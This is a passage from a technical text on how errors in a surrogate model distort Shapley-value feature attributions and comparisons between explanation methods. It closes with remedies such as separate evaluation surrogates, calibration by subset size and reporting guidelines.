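where $\hat\phi_i^{\log}(y)$ is the Shapley value computed from $\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s))$. In other words, SHAP-KL computes a separate score for each label and averages them with the surrogate's full-input probabilities as weights. The two descriptions agree if the surrogate is exact.

An error on the complete input therefore behaves differently here than in SHAP-S. In SHAP-S it shifts every score equally. In SHAP-KL it changes the weights on the labels, which can reorder the features. Suppose the flu surrogate is exact when either symptom is missing from the input but returns 0.75 instead of 0.90 when it sees both:

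| Method | Full-input prediction | Score of fever | Score of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | 0.90 (correct) | 0.230 | 0.190 |
| SHAP-S | 0.75 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| SHAP-KL | 0.90 (correct) | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| SHAP-KL | 0.75 | 0.069 | 0.082 |

SHAP-S still ranks the fever first, but SHAP-KL now ranks the cough first because 0.78 is closer to 0.75 than 0.82 is. SHAP-KL's ranking is correct for the prediction it explains, but that prediction is wrong.

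An overconfident surrogate also inflates the scores. If it doubles the log-odds for the complete two-bit input, its prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.988 and each bit's SHAP-KL score rises from 0.113 to 0.225, even if all its masked predictions are exact. The value of the complete input is zero by definition, so the usual check on the total would not detect this error.

The logarithm makes some errors on masked inputs much more costly than others. For a yes-or-no label, let $q$ be the surrogate's full-input probability and $r$ its probability for a masked input. A small change in $r$ changes the value by about

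$$\frac{q - r}{r(1 - r)}$$

times its size. Take a patient with a full-input probability of 0.5. If the right answer for some subset is 0.30 and the surrogate returns 0.29, the value is off by 0.010. If the right answer is 0.02 and the surrogate returns 0.01, the value is off by 0.341, although the probability is again only 0.01 too low. In SHAP-S, both mistakes would change the value by 0.01.

As $r$ approaches zero, the error in the value grows without limit, so a single overconfident prediction can dominate a score. This is especially concerning for rare diseases, where the correct prediction is a small probability when most of the record is hidden. But small surrogate errors barely change the KL value when the masked prediction should be close to the full one. If both should be 0.90 and the surrogate returns 0.88 for the masked input, the value is off by 0.002.

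### Sampling subsets and predicting scores

Even with a perfect surrogate, the scores are approximations in practice, because 289 blocks have too many subsets to evaluate. An analyst samples some of them instead, which adds error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, separate two sampling errors for scores averaged over a population. One comes from the limited number of records and the other from sampling only $m$ subsets. The second shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so sampling four times as many subsets halves it. Sampling more subsets does not correct errors in the values assigned to them.

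Repeating the calculation with new subsets shows how large the sampling error is, but a small sampling error doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Suppose we estimate the score of $x_1$ by revealing the two bits in random order and averaging the change in value when $x_1$ appears. With correct values, $x_1$ adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so the average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.005. With the faulty value of 0.8 for $x_1$ alone, $x_1$ adds 0.2 in either order, so the standard error is zero even though the score is 0.05 too high.

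FastSHAP adds another source of error because a network predicts the scores. Researchers call this approach amortised, since the cost of training is spread over all the inputs that the network will explain. If $\phi(\hat v)$ denotes the exact Shapley values of the surrogate's value function, the error of the network's output $\hat\phi_{\text{net}}$ splits into two parts:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{net}} - \phi(v) = \underbrace{\phi(\hat v) - \phi(v)}_{\text{surrogate error}} + \underbrace{\hat\phi_{\text{net}} - \phi(\hat v)}_{\text{amortisation error}}.$$

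One can easily estimate the amortisation error by running SHAP-S on a few dozen inputs, with the same surrogate and a very large number of subsets, and comparing the results with FastSHAP's. Longer training or a larger network may reduce this error. But the network trains only on values from the surrogate, so even perfect training would reproduce the surrogate's errors. In FastSHAP-KL, the training loss is the squared error in the divergence, so a few masked inputs with tiny probabilities can disproportionately influence the network.

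*Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey by Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy. On census data with 13 features, an amortised explainer called CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds per person and had an error of 0.007. SHAP with 4,000 sampled orders took almost a second and had an error of 0.0021. CoRTX was thus more than 6,000 times faster, with about three times the error. Both errors were measured against exact Shapley values rather than correct explanations, so they leave out any error in the value function.

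### Score errors in simulations and on real data

Olsen and colleagues ran simulations to isolate the error that comes from the values. They drew eight features from a normal distribution with known correlations, so they could calculate the correct conditional averages by drawing the hidden features thousands of times. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so they used them all, which removed the error from sampling subsets. They explained 250 predictions with each method and recorded the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true scores.

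When the original model was linear and the features were correlated, surrogates were among the least accurate methods, together with splicing. With more complex models, a neural surrogate designed for the study was generally the best of the surrogates, but methods that assumed the right feature distribution were still much more accurate. Separate regressions for each subset did best when they had the same form as the model. Separate linear regressions were the most accurate choice for a linear model with correlated features, but they performed poorly once the model contained products of features. The ranking of the methods hardly changed with 100 or 5,000 training records instead of 1,000.

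The true scores are unknown on real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured mean squared error against the original model, as Frye and colleagues did, but weighted every subset equally and left out the empty and complete subsets. Lower errors are better, and figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Abalone age | Diabetes progression | Wine quality | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
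| Splicing in random records | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative model (autoencoder) | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regressions | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate, Frye's recipe | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Neural surrogate, Olsen's recipe | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

On the census data, both neural surrogates did worse than splicing, the method they are meant to improve on. One of them also did worse than splicing on the wine data. Frye and colleagues, however, had found that their surrogate beat both splicing and a generative model on census records.

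The two studies explained different models and weighted the subsets differently, and the census test here used only 162 people. Training time probably matters too, since Olsen and colleagues report that the networks' validation errors were still falling in some of the more complex experiments. A surrogate's accuracy evidently depends heavily on how it is trained, and a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a surrogate will be accurate on another.

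As with Frye's results, the differences within a column give a lower bound on the typical error. On the census data, the surrogate built to Frye's recipe is 0.059 above the best method, so its typical error in the predicted probability of a high income is at least about 0.24. The bound for the other surrogate is about 0.14.

The method by Olsen and colleagues masks each feature with probability one half, pairs each mask with its opposite, and gives the network the mask as an additional input. Frye's method draws masks using the Shapley weights and marks missing features only with a placeholder. Olsen's method did better on all four datasets, but the networks also had different layers and training schedules, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

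A low error in the values need not mean a low error in the scores. Olsen and colleagues point out that values may be too high for some subsets and too low for others, and these errors can cancel in the Shapley formula. They measured both kinds of error in their simulations and found that methods with more accurate values generally had more accurate scores. The relationship was roughly linear, though the two rankings were not identical. This is reassuring about the usual practice of judging surrogates by their values, but it is a comparison between methods and gives little evidence about whether one surrogate's scores are right for a given person.

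They also retrained their surrogate ten times on the abalone data with different random starting weights. The measure averaged 1.214 with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the starting weights made little difference to overall accuracy.

### Importance averaged over a population

A hospital deciding whether to keep using a blood test needs to know how much the test improves predictions across all its patients. Surrogate error distorts this overall measure much less than it distorts an individual score.

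*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of a group of features as the predictive performance of the best possible predictor with all features, minus that of the best possible predictor without the group. Performance can be accuracy, AUROC, rescaled average log-likelihood or another measure. The definition concerns the data and does not refer to any particular model.

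With average log-likelihood, the importance of $x_2$ in the two-bit example is 0.051 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Now suppose that a surrogate returns 0.75 instead of 0.7 when it sees only $x_1 = 1$. Over the inputs where $x_1 = 1$, this lowers the average log-likelihood by

$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.75} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.25} \approx 0.0064.$$

These are half of all inputs, so the importance of $x_2$ is 0.054 instead of 0.051, about 6% too high. The same mistake changes the value for an individual input by 0.05. For the input of two ones, the scores become 0.175 and 0.125 instead of 0.15 each, a 17% error in each.

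The averaged measure is less sensitive because the right probability maximises the average log-likelihood, and a smooth curve is nearly flat close to its maximum. If the surrogate returned 0.725, its error would halve. The error in the individual value would also halve, but the loss would fall to about a quarter, from 0.0064 to 0.0015.

Williamson and colleagues turn this observation into a method for computing confidence intervals. Let $V(f, P)$ be the performance of predictor $f$ on population $P$, let $f_0$ be the best predictor for the true population $P_0$, and let $f_n$ and $P_n$ be the fitted predictor and the sample of $n$ records. The error in the estimated performance has three parts:

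$$V(f_n, P_n) - V(f_0, P_0) = \underbrace{V(f_0, P_n) - V(f_0, P_0)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{V(f_n, P_0) - V(f_0, P_0)}_{\text{imperfect predictor}} + r_n.$$

Since $f_0$ is the maximiser, the second part is at most a constant times the squared distance between $f_n$ and $f_0$. If that distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for ordinary sampling noise. With enough data, one can then ignore the predictor's error and calculate the interval from sampling noise alone.

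The remainder $r_n$ reflects the interaction between the predictor's errors and the records used to test it. It can be large if a flexible model has partly memorised those records. Cross-fitting addresses this by testing each predictor only on records that were not used to train it. It divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the predictor on four, measures performance on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average of the five results.

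For log-likelihood, the guarantee holds only if the predictions stay away from 0 and 1. When a group of features has exactly zero importance, the leading terms of the two performance estimates cancel and the usual interval is wrong. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the two performances on separate records. The guarantee also assumes that the predictor meets the required rate of $n^{-1/4}$, which nobody can verify from a single dataset. A surrogate that shares its weights over many subsets might not meet that rate for the subset of interest, so training a separate model for that subset is safer and takes little compute.

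SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the Shapley formula with average performance as each subset's value. When performance is measured by log-likelihood, the surrogate's error on a subset always lowers that subset's value, by the KL divergence $\Delta_S$. The error of feature $i$'s score is then the weighted average of $\Delta_S - \Delta_{S \cup \{i\}}$. A feature scores too low if showing it tends to make the surrogate less accurate, for instance because its effect is hard to learn.

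### Why choosing subsets for each input removes the protection

The theory uses one set of features for every record, chosen before any individual record is examined. Explanation methods choose different features for each input, so the central step of the theory's argument does not hold for them.

For a fixed subset, the surrogate's target, $F(y \mid x_S)$, maximises the average log-likelihood. When a method uses the complete input to choose the subset, $F(y \mid x_S, s)$ maximises it instead. Because the surrogate's target is no longer at the maximum, even a small error in the surrogate can noticeably change the average log-likelihood.

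Suppose a method shows only $x_1$ when both bits are 1 and shows something else for all other inputs. Among the inputs where the surrogate sees only $x_1 = 1$, the label is now 1 in 90% of cases. The correct surrogate still returns 0.7. If it returns 0.75 by mistake, the average log-likelihood on these inputs changes by

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.75}{0.7} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.25}{0.3} \approx +0.044.$$

The same error that subtracted 0.0064 with a fixed subset now adds 0.044, about seven times as much. Halving the error only halves the effect. If the method also has access to the surrogate's outputs or the true label, it may actively select such overestimates.

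Cross-fitting doesn't help, because the surrogate's mistake would have the same effect on new records. Training a predictor on the method's own masks would restore the protection against small errors, since its target is $F(y \mid x_S, s)$, but the predictor would also learn any code hidden in the choice of features. An evaluator has to choose between a predictor that can't learn the code and one for which small errors have little effect.

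Shapley values for individual predictions use fixed subsets, but they are not protected from small surrogate errors. They are computed from the probabilities themselves rather than from a predictor's performance, so there is no maximum near which small errors would have little effect.

### Averaging without a maximum

Averaging over a population does not give this protection by itself. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) proposes cARFi, which measures how much a given model relies on a feature beyond the information in the other features. It replaces the feature's value in each record with random draws from the feature's estimated distribution conditional on the other features, then measures how much the model's average loss rises.

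To estimate that distribution, the method trains a random forest to distinguish real records from synthetic ones, generates better synthetic records from the forest's leaves, and repeats this until the forest does no better than chance. It then treats the features as independent within each leaf. One fitted forest can supply the distribution of any feature given any others, so its role is much like that of a surrogate label model, except that it models a feature instead of the label.

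The average loss depends directly on the estimated distribution, and the correct distribution doesn't maximise or minimise it, so even a small error in the estimate changes the loss roughly in proportion. Blesch and colleagues describe what happens when the trees are too shallow or too deep. If they are too shallow, the estimated distribution misses some of the dependence between features. The replacement values then resemble those from splicing, and the model's loss can rise because the inputs are unrealistic. A redundant feature may therefore appear important, which leads to too many false positives in a statistical test. If the trees are too deep, a leaf may contain so few distinct values that the replacements barely differ from the originals, and the test misses features that matter.

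Their test for non-zero importance assumes that the forest has learned the right distribution. The p-value accounts for the limited number of test records but not for errors in the forest. Similarly, repeatedly sampling subsets does not measure errors in a surrogate.

### Scores from imputed data

Missing values can bias the surrogate before training begins. Analysts often impute them, filling each gap with an estimate. Suppose half the records in the two-bit example lack $x_2$, completely at random, and an analyst enters a 1 in every gap. Among the records with $x_1 = 1$ and an apparent $x_2 = 1$, two thirds are now imputed. The label is 1 for 70% of these imputed records, compared with 90% of those where $x_2$ was recorded as 1.

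A surrogate that learns this table perfectly gives the following values for an input of two ones:

| Shown | Correct value | Value from the imputed table |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only $x_1$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.633 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.767 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.15 | 0.117 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The errors occur only on subsets that contain the imputed feature, so they can't cancel when subsets with and without the feature are compared. The score of $x_2$ falls by two thirds. The score of $x_1$ also falls, although none of its values were missing. More records would not help, because they would contain the same proportion of imputed values. A better imputation than always filling in 1 would cause less error, but any method that gets the relationship between the features and the label wrong will distort some subsets more than others.

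Li and colleagues study this problem in data combined from several sites, where whole blocks of features are missing at some sites, for example because hospitals don't all run the same tests. They compute population-level Shapley values for a fixed model, with spliced values for the hidden features. Imputing the missing blocks first produced a bias that differed between subsets and a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. They also cite experiments by Vo and colleagues (2025) in which different imputation methods gave systematically different scores, and warn that the bias need not shrink when predictive accuracy improves.

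Their alternative, FUSHAP, computes the scores at the one site with complete labelled records and uses the incomplete sites only to reduce sampling noise. In simulations, its mean squared error was two to three times lower than with imputation and three to eight times lower than with the complete site alone. On clinical data from several centres, imputation could be worse than ignoring the other sites. FUSHAP assumes that patients who match on certain recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes and remaining features at every site. A screening step checks for sites that violate this assumption. In simulations, it flagged 82% of moderately mismatched sites and all of the strongly mismatched ones.

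A surrogate label model can avoid imputation more simply, because it already accepts inputs with missing values. A missing value can stay hidden in every training step, so that the record contributes only to subsets without that feature. If the missing values are unrelated to the patients, hiding them acts as another random mask, and the surrogate still learns the right probabilities, although from fewer records for the subsets that include the feature. If doctors order the blood test mainly for patients who look ill, the mask depends on the patient, and the surrogate learns the label distribution given that nobody ordered the test.

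## Comparing explanation methods with an imperfect surrogate

Surrogate errors can also determine which explanation method ranks highest in a comparison. In 2023 Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods by iAUC. In this comparison, the seven class-dependent methods explained the class that the original model predicted, so no method had access to the true label or could leak it.

### Ten methods on three datasets

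An iAUC closer to zero is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Computes its scores with a surrogate | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | yes | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| SHAP-KL | yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | yes | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
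| SHAP-S | yes | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | no | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
| LIME | no | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | no | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated Gradients | no | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | no | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

No method does well on every dataset. REAL-X has the best score on heart recordings and the second worst on retinal photographs. Jethani and colleagues point out that the distribution-aware methods (the first three rows) have a better average than the others on both of these datasets, though not on the discharge notes. But on the photographs the two groups' averages are −1.625 and −1.688, while scores within the distribution-aware group range from −1.400 to −1.879. Knowing a method's group is therefore little help in predicting its score.

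Some methods perform differently even though they are meant to compute the same quantity. FastSHAP-KL is a network trained to output the scores that SHAP-KL calculates directly, yet it beats SHAP-KL by 0.196 on the photographs. One possible reason is that SHAP-KL's scores are noisy, because it samples at most 8,192 subsets of the 289 blocks in each photograph, and that the network smooths out some of this noise by learning from many photographs.

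The cleanest comparison is between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, which differ only in their value function. SHAP-KL scores better by 0.022 on heart recordings and 0.027 on photographs, but worse by 0.004 on notes. Its lead is much larger on CIFAR-10, where it scores −1.008 and SHAP-S scores −1.461.

### Can a difference of 0.02 be trusted?

On the discharge notes, the best methods have an average log-likelihood of −0.614 and the worst −0.635, a difference of only 0.021. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 54.1% and 53.0% for the true label. Guessing 50% every time would give −0.693.

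For methods A and B and a fixed percentage of features shown, the measured difference is

$$C_q^A - C_q^B = \bigl(C_F^A - C_F^B\bigr) - (E_A - E_B),$$

where $C_F$ is the score with exact probabilities and $E$ is the average of $\log F(y \mid x_S) - \log q(y \mid x_S)$ over the subsets that the method selects. If the surrogate's errors cost both methods equally, they cancel. But different methods select different subsets, so there is no reason to expect this.

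It doesn't take a large error to produce a difference of 0.02. Suppose a method selects words from notes whose complete text gives readmission a probability of 0.75. The selected words alone give 0.60, but the surrogate returns 0.64. The method's average log-likelihood on these notes then rises by

$$0.75 \log\frac{0.64}{0.60} + 0.25 \log\frac{0.36}{0.40} \approx 0.022.$$

If the surrogate made this mistake on every note for one method and made no mistakes for another, it would create a gap between the two methods as large as the range of values in the whole column.

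Jethani and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each score. On the notes, the interval is −0.620 to −0.609 for LIME and −0.638 to −0.632 for Integrated Gradients, so the two don't overlap. But they don't explain how they calculated the intervals, and they mention no retraining of the surrogate. The intervals probably reflect only the choice of test records. If so, they show how much the scores would change with different patients, but not with a different surrogate.

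The intervals for the notes look too narrow even for that purpose. LIME's interval has a half-width of about 0.005, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 across the scores of the 584 notes. With a calibrated surrogate and a yes-or-no label, an average score of −0.614 would normally come with a standard deviation of about 0.4 and a half-width of about 0.03. The paper's table of running times lists 3,063 text samples, perhaps because Jethani and colleagues cut the notes into segments of 128 tokens. If the intervals treat segments of the same note as independent, that would explain part of the discrepancy.

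A ranking of two methods should rest on the interval for the difference between their scores on the same records, which the paper does not report. This interval is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest, because a note that is hard to predict lowers both scores. If the differences for individual notes had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap of 0.021 would be about 2.5 standard errors. The gap might therefore be real for this surrogate, but it is unknown whether it would remain after retraining.

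On the heart recordings, REAL-X, Grad-CAM, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL are within 0.007 of each other and their intervals overlap, so REAL-X's first place is effectively a tie. Surrogate errors on a few recordings could account for a gap of this size. If the surrogate gives a true label a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.9 along nearly the whole curve, that one recording lowers the average over 2,163 recordings by 0.004. These four methods differ from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad by about 0.05 or more, which would take a considerably larger error to explain.

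The gaps on the photographs are much larger, but the balanced test set makes them hard to interpret. Giving each of the five grades a probability of 0.2 would score −1.609, better than five of the ten methods. The explanations from those five aren't necessarily worse than no explanation, because the surrogate's probabilities suit the original mix of grades rather than the balanced one. A mismatch like this can also change which of two methods scores higher.

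If the surrogate did learn the original proportions, the mismatch is easy to correct. An evaluator can multiply the surrogate's probability for each grade by 0.2, divide by that grade's share of the original data, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The most severe grade makes up 2% of the data, so the evaluator would multiply its probability by 10 before rescaling. This requires no training or new explanations, and it would show whether FastSHAP-KL's lead depends on the mismatch.

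### When one surrogate produces and evaluates the scores

Five of the ten methods compute their scores with a surrogate. If the same surrogate is used to evaluate them, its errors can improve their results even if they don't have access to the true label.

Suppose the complete input gives a label a probability of 0.9, and two subsets each give it 0.7. The surrogate is right about the complete input but returns 0.8 for the first subset and 0.6 for the second. A method that uses this surrogate to select a subset will pick the first, because 0.8 is closer to 0.9. Scored with the same surrogate, its average log-likelihood is −0.362. A method that selects without the surrogate picks each subset half the time, because the two are equally informative, and averages −0.457. With the true probabilities, both methods would score −0.441. The first method's lead of 0.095 comes entirely from picking the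 subset whose probability the surrogate overestimates.

An evaluation surrogate with independent errors of the same size would give both methods −0.457 on average. The scores would still be slightly too low, but neither method would have an advantage.

The 2023 comparison probably used one surrogate for both purposes, as the paper's notation suggests. Jethani and colleagues do not mention a second surrogate or any time spent training one, but they also do not state that they reused the trained network.

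Sharing would matter for the paper's main comparison because all three distribution-aware methods use a surrogate, but only two of the seven class-dependent methods do. An advantage from sharing could therefore look like an advantage of being distribution-aware. Comparing SHAP-KL with SHAP-S avoids most of this problem, since both use the surrogate in nearly the same calculation.

The table also gives some evidence that the advantage was small. SHAP and SHAP-S perform the same calculation, but SHAP uses the original model with blanked features. SHAP-S should benefit both from better values and from any sharing. Yet it leads SHAP by only 0.002 on heart recordings and 0.001 on notes, and trails it by 0.025 on photographs, with overlapping intervals on all three datasets. Sharing may have helped SHAP-S while something else held it back, but a large advantage would probably have been visible.

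In the 2021 experiments by Jethani and colleagues, evaluating REAL-X only with its own predictor instead of EVAL-X would have overrated it slightly on small problems and noticeably on a large one. On the three synthetic datasets, the AUROC of its selections was only 0.001 to 0.008 higher with its own predictor. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, its accuracy was about seven percentage points higher.

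Tuning can let a method fit the surrogate's errors even if it never uses the surrogate to compute scores. In 2023 Jethani and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation records using "the associated metric", presumably iAUC. LIME and the SHAP methods could sample between 512 and 8,192 subsets, while Grad-CAM had nothing to tune. Choosing the best of five settings gives much less opportunity to exploit errors than choosing among all subsets of an image, but a fair comparison would still use a different surrogate for the final evaluation.

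### Doing without a surrogate

An evaluator could avoid surrogates by running the original model on only the selected features, but the blanked inputs introduce bias and the scores are easy to manipulate. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this manipulation on ERASER, a set of benchmarks for explanations of text classifiers.

Two ERASER scores depend on the model's confidence in its prediction. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency as the confidence given only the explanation minus the confidence given the full text. Comprehensiveness is the confidence given the full text minus the confidence once the explanation is removed. Their sum is at most 1.

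Hsia and colleagues wrapped the classifier in a second model that classifies each input as a complete text, an explanation, or the text left after an explanation is removed. For complete texts, the wrapper returns the classifier's own output, so the predictions and explanations stay the same. For the other inputs, it returns whatever confidence improves the score. On film reviews, LIME's total score rose from 0.37 to 0.82. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.77 with the wrapper, more than twice LIME's original total.

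A surrogate that the evaluator trains independently blocks this trick, since the wrapper does not affect its outputs. Some deliberate attacks can still succeed, as Hsia and colleagues showed when they also fooled EVAL-X by training imitations of it. But most researchers comparing methods are not trying to cheat, and for them an independent surrogate removes the accidental advantage.

### Separate surrogates and repeated training

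The simplest remedy is to train a second surrogate and use it only for evaluation. On the hardware used in 2023, training the surrogate took 17 minutes for heart recordings, 39 minutes for discharge notes and 22 hours for photographs. The explanations don't need to be recomputed. Scoring ten methods at 13 points on the curve takes 325,000 predictions for the 2,500 photographs, whereas SHAP-S alone needs 1.28 million at its lowest setting.

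A single evaluation surrogate still leaves its own errors in the ranking. With $J$ surrogates and $n$ independent test records, the variance of the average difference between two methods is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{records}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{surrogate}}}{J}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{surrogate}}$ is how much the difference varies from one trained surrogate to another. A study with one surrogate can't estimate this variation, however many test records it uses. If $\sigma_{\text{surrogate}}$ were 0.01, using a single surrogate would add an uncertainty of about ±0.02, enough to cast doubt on every difference between methods on the discharge notes.

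Suppose LIME leads another method by 0.030, 0.012, 0.021, 0.005 and 0.027 when the two are compared using five different surrogates. The average lead is 0.019, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.032, which is wide because there are only five values. LIME would then be fairly likely to stay ahead if the surrogate were retrained, but the size of its lead would be uncertain. If the other method had been well ahead with one of the five surrogates, the interval would probably include zero.

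Changing only the random seed doesn't reveal mistakes that all the surrogates share. Training each surrogate on a different random sample of records also captures some of the uncertainty from the data, but the surrogates would still share any errors caused by the architecture or an unsuitable choice of masks. When Olsen, Glad and colleagues retrained their surrogate ten times, its overall accuracy barely changed, but that doesn't show how much a comparison between methods would change.

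### Masks that match the test

The evaluation surrogate should be trained on masks of the sizes that the inclusion curve uses. For 289 blocks, the curve's 13 points have 0, 3, 15, 29, 44, 73, 145, 217, 246, 261, 275, 287 and 289 blocks visible. If a fair coin flip decided whether each block was visible, training masks would have about 145 visible blocks, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so only one of the 13 points would be a typical size. Given the spacing of the points, that one has 25% of the weight in the iAUC, and the other 75% would be on sizes that almost never occurred in training.

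Drawing the subset size first, either uniformly or from the 13 values, solves this without extra computation. Jethani and colleagues require only that every subset has a non-zero probability and don't specify how they drew their masks in 2023, so it is unclear whether their surrogate had this problem.

The selected subsets differ from random ones in more than size. An explanation of a retinal photograph may show a compact patch around a lesion, while a random mask scatters its blocks over the whole image. Training the surrogate on each photograph with the mask chosen for it would let the surrogate learn any information about the label that the mask itself encodes. An evaluator could instead take the masks that the methods chose for some photographs and apply them at random to others. The masks would then have realistic shapes but carry no information about the photographs they cover, so the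 surrogate's target would still be $F(y \mid x_S)$.

### Calibration by subset size

Overconfidence can change the ranking even when it affects all methods in the same way. Suppose method A always shows features that give the likelier label a probability of 0.8. Method B's features give it 0.9 for half of the records and 0.5 for the rest. If the surrogate doubles all the log-odds, the average log-likelihoods are:

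| Method | Exact probabilities | Overconfident surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.500 | −0.615 |
| B | −0.509 | −0.572 |

A is slightly better, but the surrogate puts B ahead because half of B's predictions are 0.5, which doubling the log-odds doesn't change.

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct this. It divides the log-odds by a constant chosen to maximize the log-likelihood on validation records. In the example, a constant of 2 restores the exact probabilities and the right order. Since a surrogate can be overconfident with many features visible and underconfident with few, each point on the curve needs its own constant, fitted on random masks that leave that many features visible. Fitting all 13 constants takes very little computation.

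A constant for each subset size can't fix errors that differ between subsets of the same size, such as +0.1 and −0.1 in the sharing example. The linear correction by Sridhar, Xue and Wong worked, which gives some reason to expect calibration to help. But they corrected an ordinary classifier, and a surrogate trained on masks may have less of the error their correction removed.

### Dedicated models and simulated data

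A more direct check is to train dedicated models for a few of the subsets that the methods selected and compare them with the surrogate. A 2021 check with 2,048 models changed the order of L2X and INVASE on one dataset, so such corrections can matter when methods score closely.

If a dedicated model takes as long to train as the surrogate, training 50 of them would take 14 hours for heart recordings and about 46 days for photographs. Starting from the surrogate's weights and continuing to train with one fixed mask would probably be much faster, although the resulting model might keep some of the surrogate's mistakes.

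Fifty subsets are enough to detect large errors but not to rank two methods with similar scores. Suppose an evaluator re-scores two methods on 50 records with dedicated models, and the correction to their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across records. The average correction has a standard error of 0.014, which is too large to resolve a gap of 0.02.

For small tables, this check takes much less compute with TabPFN, which needs no retraining. The evaluator deletes the hidden columns from the training table, gives TabPFN the remaining columns and the labels, and repeats this for the next subset. TabPFN also makes errors, but they are unlikely to match those of a surrogate trained on masked records, so agreement between the two would be reassuring.

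With simulated data, researchers can rank the methods once using exact probabilities and once using the surrogate, then check whether the rankings agree. The synthetic datasets from 2021 would suit this. The calculation takes little compute, and this is the only one of these checks that measures the full error rather than comparing one estimate with another. But a surrogate that ranks methods correctly with eleven independent features may not do so with 289 blocks of a photograph, so the simulations should resemble the real data as closely as possible.

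### What a study should report

A study that ranks explanation methods with a surrogate should report:

- whether the surrogate learned from labels or from the original model's outputs, and whether the test set has the same class proportions as the training data;
- how training drew the masks and what replaced the hidden features;
- the surrogate's log loss and calibration on new records, separately for each subset size, including the empty and complete inputs;
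- which methods used the evaluation surrogate to compute scores or choose settings;
- how many evaluation surrogates the study trained, what varied between them, and the difference between the leading methods under each;
- confidence intervals for differences on the same records, with a statement of whether they include retraining;
- the results of any check against dedicated models or known probabilities.
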